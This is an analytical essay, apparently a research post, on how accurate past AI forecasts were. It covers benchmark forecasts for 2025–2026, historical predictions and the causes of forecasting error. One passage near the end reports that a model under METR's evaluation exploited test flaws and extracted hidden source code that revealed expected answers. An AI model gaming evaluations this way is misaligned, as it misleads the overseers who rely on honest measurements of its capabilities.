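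The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, partly by luck. The median was about 30% too low among people who answered before the news about o3 and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards, and the combined median fell between the two. The reviewer at Epoch AI, who works with the benchmark, wrote in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by December.

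Participants' forecasts were least accurate for Cybench. Some ignored how quickly its scores were already rising. Others misjudged what companies would publish, expecting them to withhold high scores that might suggest their models could carry out cyberattacks.

Two of the other results are less reliable than they appear. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems and one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and a rival model might have scored higher. OSWorld's organisers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecasts were for a somewhat different test.

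Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than other forecasters did, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were less accurate on questions about AI's effects outside the laboratory. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An accurate forecast of test scores is therefore a poor guide to how much customers will pay for the software.

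### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming tasks. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on the problems for the third quarter of 2025, reaching the experts' 2030 figure about five years early.

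The organisers of LiveCodeBench Pro keep adding new problems, so later models may score lower on later sets. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges this but notes that the 2026 question will still resolve at 33% or more, because it is based on the best score.

The miss may also partly reflect the small size of the problem set. One reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only fifteen hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. A score of five out of fifteen would be unremarkable for a model that could solve anywhere from about 12% to 62% of such problems. When several models attempt several small sets, the highest score also tends to reflect luck as well as ability. The experts were too cautious about how the question would resolve, but they may have underestimated the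 software's ability by much less than the miss suggests.

Other forecasts for 2026 have also proved too low. In mid-January the writer of the blog Planned Obsolescence forecast the length of software tasks that a model would complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. By early March the forecast already looked too low. Forecasts of task length may soon be impossible to score, because METR, the research organisation that measures it, considers any measurement above sixteen hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at sixteen hours or more.

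The same writer had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. The prediction seemed to have failed that summer, after news of AI proofs of dozens of obscure theorems, but the case was ambiguous because it depended on what counted as a paper by AI. Benchmark scores mostly avoid this problem.

### How much code AI writes

Company leaders have made some of the boldest coding forecasts, but no benchmark settles them. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90% of the code." He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development*, which quotes both forecasts. The first forecast came due between June and September 2025 and the second in March 2026.

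Amodei did not specify whose code he meant. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took him to mean all code produced anywhere, which is the natural reading of "the code". On that reading he was wrong. ITPro found after six months that many developers had adopted AI tools but the forecast had not come true.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* tests a more charitable reading, that Amodei's forecast was about his own company, Anthropic. Several articles had reported that Anthropic had reached 90%, after Amodei discussed the subject with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce. Redwood Research thinks the articles fairly summarized what Amodei told Benioff, but doubts that the figure was true. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) supports that doubt, reporting that Claude had written over 80% of the code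 the company merged in May 2026. If "over 80%" means less than 90%, the forecast was still unfulfilled at Anthropic eight months after its final date, though it was close.

He also did not specify how to measure the share. Counting lines, the obvious method, can mislead because a short script can generate thousands of lines that nobody needs, and a programmer may rewrite half of what a model produced. The second forecast is even harder to score because by saying "may" he committed to very little. If we treat it as a prediction that AI would write nearly all code by March 2026, it was wrong on both readings.

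Mark Zuckerberg made a more modest forecast in April 2025. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) quotes him as expecting AI to do "maybe half the development" on one project at Meta in the next year. Development includes designing and testing software as well as writing it. Outsiders cannot check this forecast or his other one about Meta's code.

Few such public claims include a probability. *2025 in AI predictions* lists one that does, Aidan McLau's estimate of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The Millennium Prize problems are famous open problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. None of the models solved one that year, so his forecast has a squared gap of 0.36. Public predictions about mathematics could evidently be too bold in the same years that tournament forecasters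 were too cautious.

### Flawed problems and leaked answers

Flaws in a benchmark can change how accurate a forecast looks. If a test rejects correct answers, scores stay too low and forecasters seem too optimistic. If a model saw the problems in training, it may score higher than it would on new ones, which makes forecasters seem too cautious.

SWE-bench Verified has both problems. It consists of 500 tasks from real Python projects, and a model passes a task if its code changes pass a set of automatic tests. Epoch AI thought that 5% to 10% of the tasks contained errors and therefore doubted that errors had held scores down to about 80%. But in February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. Because OpenAI chose these tasks for their difficulty, the 59.4% does not apply to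 the whole benchmark, but even if the other 362 tasks had no errors, at least 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

A program that solved every sound task and failed every flawed one would then score about 84%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, and the median forecast had been 88%. The flawed tasks could therefore explain much of the apparent overestimate.

Models still passed some of the 82 flawed tasks. In Epoch AI's tests, 87% of all the tasks had been solved by at least one model, which is only possible if models passed about fifteen or more of the flawed ones. They may have written exactly what the tests required by chance, or remembered the published solution. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

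With a score of 80.9%, the best model could have solved anywhere from about 77% of the sound tasks, if it passed all 82 flawed ones, to about 97%, if it passed none of them. The forecast of 88% lies in the middle of that range, so we can't tell whether the forecasters were too optimistic or too cautious about what the software could do.

The most accurate forecast of 2025, which was for FrontierMath, is open to a similar doubt. In June 2026, the benchmark's developers released a version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Wrong answers in the key would normally lower a good program's score, so the best system of 2025 was probably somewhat better at these problems than its score of 40.7% would imply.

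Leaked answers cannot explain most of the forecasts that were too low. The MATH benchmark's test problems have been public since 2021, and outsiders can't check whether companies followed the rule against training on them. But the International Mathematical Olympiad uses new problems every year, and software reached its gold-medal standard in 2025. Superforecasters had given this only a 2.3% chance.

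### The size of the errors

The table gives each score as recorded by the test's organisers or under the question's rules. "Too low" means the forecast was below the actual result, and differences between percentages are in percentage points.

| Forecast | Made | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 (Hypermind) | 2021 | Too low | 38 points |
| MATH, June 2023 (Hypermind) | 2021 | Too low | 49 points |
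| MATH, June 2025 (Hypermind) | 2021 | Too low | At least 43 points |
| MMLU, June 2022 (Hypermind) | 2021 | Too low | 11 points |
| MMLU, June 2023 (Hypermind) | 2022 | Too low | 14 points |
| MATH, June 2023 (Metaculus) | 2022–2023 | Too high | 7 points |
| Four AI results (superforecasters) | 2022 | Too low | Gave them 9.7% on average |
| The same four results (domain experts) | 2022 | Too low | Gave them 24.6% on average |
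| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 2024–2025 | About right | 0.03 too low |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 2024–2025 | About right | 1 point too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 2024–2025 | Too high | 7 points |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 2024–2025 | Too low | 13 points |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 2024–2025 | Too low | 20 points |
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, 2026 (expert panel) | 2025 | Too low | At least 19 points |
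| AI writes 90% of code (Amodei) | 2025 | Too early | At least eight months, even at Anthropic |

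## Why the forecasts erred

Most of the large errors before 1992 were predicted dates that were too early, whereas the forecasts of test scores made in 2021 and 2022 were mostly too low. An explanation has to cover both. People have proposed at least eight causes, most of which would push forecasts in one direction. We can therefore test each cause by looking for cases where it was present but the error went the other way, or where it was absent but the same error happened.

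### Extrapolating from a demonstration

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI research, accused the field of a "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that a first success lies on a continuous path to the goal, so that any improvement counts as progress towards it. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) gives more recent examples, such as a description of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence".

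Extrapolating from early successes leads to dates that are too early, because researchers tend to solve the easiest problems first. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) reported that quick early successes had convinced many researchers that a working system was "just around the corner", although the problems still unsolved were the hard ones. Dostert's forecast is a clear example. Hutchins records that Dostert said in the same statement that the 1954 experiment had "definitely established" that electronic translation was feasible, which shows that he was reasoning from the demonstration.

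Demonstrations may be so persuasive because people tend to make predictions as extreme as their evidence, even when that evidence is a poor guide to the outcome. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) describes an editor who likes a manuscript better than nineteen out of twenty others and therefore expects its sales to be in the top 5%. But sales are hard to predict from a manuscript, so the best forecast is much closer to the average. Similarly, an impressive demonstration may lead people to forecast too early a date.

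But a first step is sometimes followed by rapid progress. Dostert compared his demonstration to the Wright brothers' flights of 1903, and only sixteen years after those flights, two pilots crossed the Atlantic nonstop. The forecasters of 2021 made the opposite mistake from Dostert's. They saw that the best system could solve very few of the MATH problems and expected slow progress, but within a year software could solve half of them.

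### Knowledge of the world

A program can handle most inputs correctly and still fail on the rare ones that depend on facts about the world, such as the size of a toy box. Mitchell argues that forecasters overlook this obstacle because people are largely unaware of how much their own minds do, and so assume that whatever is easy for them will be easy for software. She quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said in 2016 that if a typical person can do a mental task in less than a second, we can probably automate it now or soon.

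The 1964 and 1973 panels fit this explanation well, since their worst errors were about software that had to interpret language or faces. But nobody recorded how the panel members arrived at their dates, so we can only infer that this was the cause.

Chess is evidence against blaming the errors on tasks' need for knowledge of the world, because a chess program needs none. Muehlhauser quotes Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so the task took four times as long as Simon expected, about the same ratio as for dictation. Vague definitions and slow adoption can't explain the error either, because the prediction was clearly defined and didn't depend on anybody adopting a product.

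The obstacle has also shrunk. In 2021, Mitchell listed translation between hundreds of languages among the tasks that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines. In 2022, AI researchers expected that software would take another ten years to answer questions with no definite answer, but ChatGPT could arguably do this within months of the forecast.

### Waiting for other people

Specialists may correctly estimate when a laboratory will be able to do something but allow too little time for people to adopt it. The ASRU surveys contain good evidence of this. According to Moore and Marxer, the median forecasts in 2009 were that all mobile devices would have speech recognition by 2019, and that by 2025 people would do most of their mobile phone searches by voice. That left only six years for people to change their habits. In 2021 the medians were 2025 and 2042, a gap of seventeen years.

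We know fairly directly what the forecasters missed in two other cases. Airline passengers could book flights on a website, so they did not book them by talking to a machine. The Semantic Web spread slowly because publishers had little reason to describe their data until search engines gave them one.

Adoption can also be faster than people expect. The combined revenue of three AI companies at the end of 2025 was almost twice the median forecast. Adoption delays are probably longest when a product depends on many people acting at once. The agent in the 2001 Semantic Web article would have been useless until many clinics had published their data, whereas anyone can start using a chatbot alone.

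### Loose definitions

A forecaster who words a prediction loosely may have an easy version of the task in mind, while the people who judge it later expect a harder one. The predicted date then looks too early.

The names researchers give their work can have the same effect. Mitchell cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who warned in 1976 that a programmer who calls part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He suggested a name like "G0034", so that the programmer would have to show that the code understood anything. Mitchell thinks benchmark names mislead people in the same way. After software outscored people on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, a headline said it had outperformed humans in understanding language, although the benchmark tests only a narrow version of that ability.

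How late Dostert's forecast was depends heavily on the definition. But it was late on every reading, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation.

Vague wording can also make a forecast look too late, as it probably did with speech researchers' 2015 date for dictation on most new PCs. But the forecast for MATH scores in 2022 was far too low even though the scoring rules were precise.

### Incentives and the press

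Researchers who need money have a reason to promise early results. Patrick Winston, the head of MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was scarce, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" (quoted in Muehlhauser). Such promises are hard to tell from honest mistakes. Bar-Hillel, quoted in Asia Times (2020), wrote that translation researchers had misled both themselves and the agencies that funded them.

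Newspapers can make a forecast bolder than the original. Dostert limited his forecast to certain fields, but according to Hutchins, the *Christian Science Monitor* reported that IBM and Georgetown expected machines to be translating "all languages with equal aplomb and dispatch" within a few years.

But the press also reported doubts. Time's *Translation Trouble* covered an article in which Bar-Hillel gave up hope that a machine could ever translate literature acceptably. The article, Bar-Hillel (1954), was more hopeful than that headline suggests, since Bar-Hillel argued that machines could obviously achieve something with scientific papers.

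Incentives may also affect who becomes an expert, since people who expect rapid progress in a field are more likely to join it. AI Impacts guessed that this makes the median forecast of human-level AI about two decades earlier, a larger effect than the bias in published remarks. It gave no estimate for narrow tasks.

Forecasts can be far too early even without such incentives. RAND's panelists answered anonymously and had little to gain from naming an early date, but their forecast for grammatical translation was decades too early. The speech researchers who withheld their 1997 survey were certainly thinking of their funders, but the forecasts had already been written down, so withholding them changed only what outsiders could read.

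### Planning from the inside

People often underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Kahneman and Tversky called this the planning fallacy. They argued that planners think about the steps of their current project (the "internal approach") and neglect how long similar projects have taken (the "external approach").

The internal approach goes wrong because many unlikely problems add up. Suppose a project could be delayed in ten independent ways, each with a 10% probability. The chance of avoiding all ten is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, so some delay is likely even though no particular one is. Planners who add time for delays usually add too little, because they stay too close to their first estimate. RAND's panels may have done this, since even the date by which they were 90% sure translation would be solved was much too early.

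Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured the effect by asking 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. Those who finished before the study ended had predicted an average of 33.9 days but took 55.5. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of only 48.6 days. In a later experiment, people who predicted when someone else would finish a task overestimated the time.

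If the same is true of software, we would expect people building a system to forecast too early and outsiders to forecast too late. Japan's Fifth Generation project is an example of the first, as is Amodei's forecast about AI-written code if he meant his own company. The superforecasters of 2022 are an example of the second, since they were outsiders and much too cautious about AI. We don't know how the forecasters reasoned in any of these cases. ARPA's speech programme doesn't fit the pattern, because it met nearly all its targets on time. RAND's panels don't fit either, because they were far too early about software that few of their members were building.

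The planning fallacy also looks too small to explain the errors. Students took about 1.6 times as long as they predicted to finish their theses, while translation, dictation and tutoring took roughly four or five times as long as the panels expected. Finishing a thesis was also known to be possible, whereas in 1964 nobody knew how to write a program that translated well. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledge that some forecasts, such as the date of a cure for leukaemia, have few or no similar cases to compare with.

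### Round numbers and constant lead times

Experts often answer with round numbers, as they did in the 2016 survey and all five ASRU surveys. Rounding alone can't explain the large errors, since saying ten years instead of eight or thirteen changes a forecast by only two or three years.

A predicted lead time that barely changes can cause larger errors. In five surveys over 24 years, speech researchers estimated when voice control would be as common in cars as power windows. Their median answers were 10, 9, 11, 10 and 9 years away. Taking 2022 as the year this came true, the 1997 forecast was fifteen years too early, the 2009 forecast was about right, and the 2021 forecast was eight years too late.

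Not every forecast recedes like this. For the ten-minute telephone conversation, the median stayed at 2050 in the first three surveys, so the lead time shrank from 53 years to 41. AI Impacts found only weak evidence that people tend to place human-level AI about twenty years away. Other dates recede by more than a year each year. Luu gives the example of Ray Kurzweil, who in 2001 expected unlimited life expectancy by 2011 and in 2016 expected it by 2029.

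### A change of method

Experts usually base their forecasts on the methods they know, so a task may be solved much sooner than they expect if a better method replaces them. In a 1963 essay that Muehlhauser quotes, the information theorist Claude Shannon warned that forecasters extrapolate from past trends and "cannot foresee the great and sudden mutations in scientific evolution," so they predict faster trains but not the aeroplane.

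The clearest example is the 41% of speech researchers who said in 2003 that their field would never abandon hidden Markov models. Another is Bar-Hillel, who wrote in 1960 that one should "never let the machine make decisions by itself on purely frequential reasons", meaning based only on how often each translation of a word occurs. He feared that the result would be fluent text with mistakes that readers could not detect. That worry was reasonable and still applies to language models. But he had rejected the general approach that later produced good translations, so his forecast that machines would "never approach" qualified translators was too pessimistic.

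Some experts saw that a new method might be necessary. Shannon suggested in 1961 that translation and pattern recognition might need a computer in which no single component had a simple function. That describes a neural network fairly well, but he did not predict when anyone would build a useful one.

Expecting too much from a new method can also make a forecast too early. The Fifth Generation's planners expected parallel machines that reasoned with logic to make a translator possible, but the project produced only the machines. Some forecasts were too late even though no new method was involved. The MATH record of June 2022 came largely from a bigger language model with more mathematical training text, so the forecasters mainly underestimated a method they already knew.

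### The causes compared

The table matches the causes to the cases. Evidence is "direct" if the forecasters' words, published reports or repeated surveys show that the cause contributed to the error, and "inferred" if the cause is only consistent with the error.

| Cause | Usual error | Direct evidence | Inferred only | Cases against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small demonstration | Too early | Translation, 1954 | AI specialists, 1973 | MATH, 2021 |
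| Knowledge of the world | Too early | None | Panels of 1964 and 1973, Fifth Generation | Chess, 1957; open-ended questions, 2022 |
| Feasible but not in common use | Too early | Flight booking, Semantic Web | Speech search on phones | AI revenue, 2025 |
| Loose definitions | Mostly too early | Translation, 1954 | Dictation on PCs, 2015 (too late) | Chess, 1957; MATH, 2021 |
| Incentives and the press | Too early | Newspaper reports, 1954; withheld survey, 1997 | Dostert's own forecast | RAND panels, 1964 |
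| Planning from the inside | Too early | None for software tasks | Fifth Generation, Amodei | ARPA speech programme, RAND panels |
| Constant lead times | Either | Voice control in cars | Researcher surveys, 2016 and 2022 | Ten-minute telephone conversation |
| Change of method | Too late | Hidden Markov models, Bar-Hillel's "never" | Putnam competition, 2016 | Fifth Generation |

The first six causes mostly make forecasts too early, and a change of method makes them too late. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) calls these two difficulties "unseen obstacles" and "unseen paths". No single cause explains every case, and we can't measure how much each contributed because several were usually present together. In Dostert's case alone, the demonstration, the vague wording and the need for money all biased the forecast in the same direction.

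### The change of direction after 2016

Several causes of too-early predictions were weaker in the forecasts of 2021 and 2022. The questions were about test scores or what a laboratory could do, so forecasters did not have to guess how quickly the public would adopt a product. Benchmarks had precise rules. Few forecasters were predicting the results of their own projects, and some earned prizes for accuracy. Software that learned from examples also relied less on people to supply knowledge of the world. We would therefore expect more of these forecasts to be too late.

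Forecasts were still too early where the old causes of error remained. Mitchell quotes Elon Musk's 2019 promise that there would be over a million fully self-driving cars within a year, which had not come true by mid-2021. Amodei, the head of an AI company, made loosely worded forecasts about code that were also too early. Public remarks by people with something to sell therefore seem to have been too early in both 1954 and 2025, whereas the errors in surveys and tournaments changed direction.

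This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. It came from the same cases that support it, so they cannot test it independently. Most of the 2021 and 2022 forecasts that were too late also failed to account for the rapid improvement of language models, so they may amount to one large surprise rather than many separate ones.

The direction of the errors also shows no clear pattern over time. Speech researchers' forecasts for dictation had already shifted from too early to too late by 2009. The 2016 survey was about right overall, and the forecasts for the end of 2025 missed in both directions.

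Part of the change may also come from counting forecasts before their predicted dates have passed, which exaggerates the share that were too late. But this does not affect forecasts of a score on a fixed day, such as those for MATH in June 2022.

### Are early failures just better remembered?

Early forecasters may have been no more optimistic than later ones, and may only seem so because we remember their worst failures. This is more likely because a forecast of five years can be at most five years too late, but it can be too early by any number of years. The largest errors among short forecasts will therefore be dates that were too early.

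The surviving record is also lopsided. Muehlhauser examined 65 individual forecasts of human-level AI and found that about 70% came from three groups, one of them the first AI scientists. Sceptics had less reason to publish, but some expressed doubts in public. At a panel discussion in 1961, Marvin Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who later chaired ALPAC, replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

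The surveys allow a fairer test because their organisers recorded the questions and answers before anyone knew which forecasts would fail. The 1964 and 1973 panels predicted translation, dictation and tutoring decades too early, so selective memory did not create these errors. But RAND's panels also predicted legal searches and central data stores slightly too late, and hardly anybody mentions those errors. People probably remember early forecasters as too optimistic more often than they were, but the forecasters were too optimistic about software that had to understand language.

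## How to judge an expert forecast in the light of the record

Several people have studied large collections of old forecasts to learn when to believe, adjust or ignore a new expert forecast. Most of those old forecasts concern general AI or technology as a whole, so their lessons may not apply to a specific task.

### What large collections of forecasts show

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 dated predictions of general AI made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. The experts' dates were often fifty years apart. Experts placed general AI 16 to 25 years ahead in 21 of their 62 predictions (34%), and non-experts did so in 13 of their 33 (39%). The lead times of the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much the same. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing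 and that everyone should be far less certain about such dates.

The record gives little support to the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Among the 55 predictions for which the predictor's lifespan could be estimated, only 12 gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death.

These comparisons measure how far ahead people look, not how often they are right. Nobody had built general AI by 2012, so only the failed predictions could be scored. Armstrong and Sotala accept that the experts might still prove more accurate. The samples are also small. With 33 non-experts, the comparisons could easily miss a real difference of nearly 20 percentage points between the groups.

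AI Impacts replied in 2015 that most of the evidence against expert predictions was weak. If dates are scattered over a century, most individuals must be wrong, but the middle of the group may still be close. The speech researchers of 1997 disagreed widely about human-level transcription, yet their median was about right for clear speech. AI Impacts added that non-experts' predictions may resemble experts' because non-experts get their dates from experts, and that errors in Armstrong and Sotala's analysis had put the similarity in doubt. It took the over-representation of optimists more seriously. Overall, it thought predictions of general AI were less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative.

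For specific tasks, the more useful part of Armstrong and Sotala's paper is its list of conditions, drawn from psychology, in which experts judge well. Experts do better when similar problems recur, when they can break a problem into parts, and when they soon find out whether they were right. General AI meets hardly any of these conditions, but a benchmark with a new score every few months meets several. The record roughly fits this pattern, since people who forecast benchmark scores a year ahead for the end of 2025 did well, while the panels of 1964 and 1973 had to wait decades for feedback. But feedback doesn't guarantee improvement. Hypermind's forecast for MMLU was still far too low a year after its first big miss.

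Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money, from "insight", which needs a new idea. They expect people to predict grind better. Office mail and ARPA's speech targets fit this expectation, as does translation, which needed ideas that nobody had in 1964. The 2022 MATH score does not fit, because it needed no new idea and forecasters still missed it badly.

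Muehlhauser asked whether AI has been overhyped so often that we should expect today's forecast dates to be too early. He found that the optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that researchers remembered its failure. After about 1973, few experts treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Moving a later expert's date further into the future to correct for the 1960s may therefore repeat a correction the expert has already made. Muehlhauser also admits he can't be confident he would have sided with the critics at the time, which is a reason to be cautious about calling the old mistakes obvious.

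Luu graded well-known futurists' predictions on many subjects. Ray Kurzweil is widely credited with 86% accuracy on one list of predictions, but Luu checked the list and got 7%. Michio Kaku scored 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google, scored 50%. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mainly by betting against other people's bold claims. Luu concluded that the more accurate predictors knew their subject deeply and learned from past errors, while the others applied a few big ideas to everything.

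Luu took the futurists from a list on Wikipedia but picked the better predictors from memory, which makes the comparison less convincing. The same list of predictions also received scores of both 86% and 7%, which suggests that such scores depend heavily on how generously the grader reads the wording. For software tasks, the record supports the advice to learn from errors more than the advice to trust deep knowledge. Steinhardt published his reasoning, checked it afterwards, and was among the more accurate forecasters of 2023. The researchers who said in 2003 that they would never abandon hidden Markov models knew speech recognition as well as anyone, but they were wrong.

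### Whether to move the date

Moving an expert's date later makes most sense for remarks by people with something to sell, and for dates by which most people are supposed to be using a product. The worst errors on record were dates that were too early. Builders overlook obstacles, and anyone looking for money gains from an early date. Multiplying the waits that AI specialists forecast in 1973 by four would have been nearly right for dictation and much closer for tutoring. But the same rule would have moved the 2016 survey's date for a good school essay from 2023 to 2044, and even multiplying that survey's waits by 1.5 made its Brier score worse.

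The opposite view, that expert dates are now too late, draws on the benchmark forecasts since 2021. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of Planned Obsolescence describes her January 2026 forecast of task lengths, which soon looked too low. When she made it, the best model could complete tasks of about five hours half the time. The trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, which was half her year-end median with ten months left.

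Moving every date earlier doesn't work either. Dividing the forecast waits in the 2016 survey by 1.5 also made its score worse, and software still hasn't publicly beaten the best Angry Birds players. The right correction can also change quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* tracks named forecasters' dates for general AI. In 2023 and 2024 the dates mostly moved earlier, in 2025 they moved later, and in early 2026 they moved earlier again. Anyone who expected the latest shift to continue would have been wrong twice.

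Armstrong and Sotala's remedy was to keep the date and widen the range around it, which guards against errors in both directions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. The total variance is therefore about twice that of a typical expert, which makes the spread $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, times as wide. A reader with only one expert's range should widen it by about 40% to allow for what other experts would have said, and further to allow for mistakes they all share.

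It is harder to say how much to widen a forecast's range. Grammatical translation took up to five times as long as RAND's panel expected, and software reached the Putnam standard in a little over a quarter of the predicted time. A range that covers both errors would turn a forecast of "ten years" into three to fifty years. Even that range would have been too narrow for the 2022 forecast for questions with no definite answer. These errors are among the worst on record, so most forecasts need less widening, and the one-year forecasts for 2025 needed almost none. Very wide ranges are also of little use. Muehlhauser quotes the AI pioneer John McCarthy as saying in 1977 that human-level AI would take "five to 500 years", which is hard to fault but doesn't help with planning.

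Another option is to ignore the experts and extend a trend. Simple rules often beat human judgement, as they did in the 2022 tournament, but choosing the trend is difficult. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time since 2024 of 109 days with the old set of tasks and 89 days with the new one. The older estimate was about seven months. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, and doubling every 89 days multiplies it by 17. *METR Time Horizons* treats the faster pace as a sign that general AI may be near, but still predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a large share of spending on computing.

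According to Luu's review, extrapolation misled Kurzweil about life expectancy. In 2001 he took it to be rising by almost half a year every year and assumed that the rise would speed up. American life expectancy was rising by only about 0.2 years a year, and the growth was not accelerating. Extrapolating a trend is safest over one or two doublings, and when somebody can explain what keeps the trend going.

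There is little reason to prefer superforecasters to experts automatically, even though superforecasters have a proven record and usually have nothing to sell. On the tournament's questions, they did about as well as the experts overall and worse on AI.

### Six checks

None of these policies works for every forecast, so it makes more sense to check the forecast itself. At least one of these checks would have flagged most of the large errors in the record, though not always in time to show whether the date was too early or too late.

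1. *Which stage of "solved" does the forecast mean?* A date for common use depends on customers and competitors as well as on software.
2. *How will somebody decide whether it came true?* If two reasonable judges could disagree, the date means little.
3. *Has the lead time shrunk between surveys?* The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain was about 20 years away. In 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, which was 24 years away.
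4. *Does measured progress support it?* A demonstration on hand-picked examples is not a measurement, and neither is a trend from a few unrepresentative tests.
5. *Would different wording produce a different date?* If so, the true uncertainty is at least as large as the gap.
6. *What does the forecaster gain?* Funding, sales and attention all reward bold dates. A forecaster with nothing to gain can still be wrong, but probably for other reasons.

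### An open forecast about eight-hour tasks

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports when its panel expected an AI model to succeed 80% of the time, as measured by METR's benchmark, on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answers, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026, were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

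A forecast judged by a benchmark result is a forecast about what is feasible. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the benchmark tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike many office jobs. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. An "eight-hour" task could therefore take a specialist less than an hour.

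Deciding whether the forecast has come true is harder than it looks. METR fits a curve for each model that gives the chance of success $p$ on a task that takes a person time $t$. It has roughly this form:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h_{50})^{k}}$$

Here $h_{50}$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $k$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve gives an 80% success rate. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, while the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, more than five times as long. If that ratio holds, a model with an 80% horizon of eight hours would have a 50% horizon of at least 41 hours. A horizon that long is well beyond what METR could measure reliably when the panel answered, and METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks.

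Cheating makes the result even less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had run in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts, so two judges with the same data could disagree about when the eight-hour mark was reached.

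Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This should make long horizons easier to measure, but the forecast may now be scored on different tasks from those the panel had in mind.

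The lead-time check needs at least two surveys, and the institute had no earlier answers to this question. It did ask twice about AI's overall impact by 2040. On a scale from 1 to 10, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups had come to expect a slightly larger impact, but we can infer little from that about the date for eight-hour tasks.

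Measured progress suggests the dates are too late, at least for the benchmark. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR published the Mythos result of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, so many panelists had probably already answered. Eight hours is only 1.4 doublings above that result. The table shows when the horizon would reach eight hours at three speeds, counting from May 2026. The last column starts instead from 16 minutes in October 2026, Naam's estimate of the 80% horizon for real research work inside OpenAI.

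| Time per doubling | Eight hours on METR's benchmark | Eight hours on real work at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | October 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| 7 months | Early 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 12 months | September 2027 | Late 2031 |

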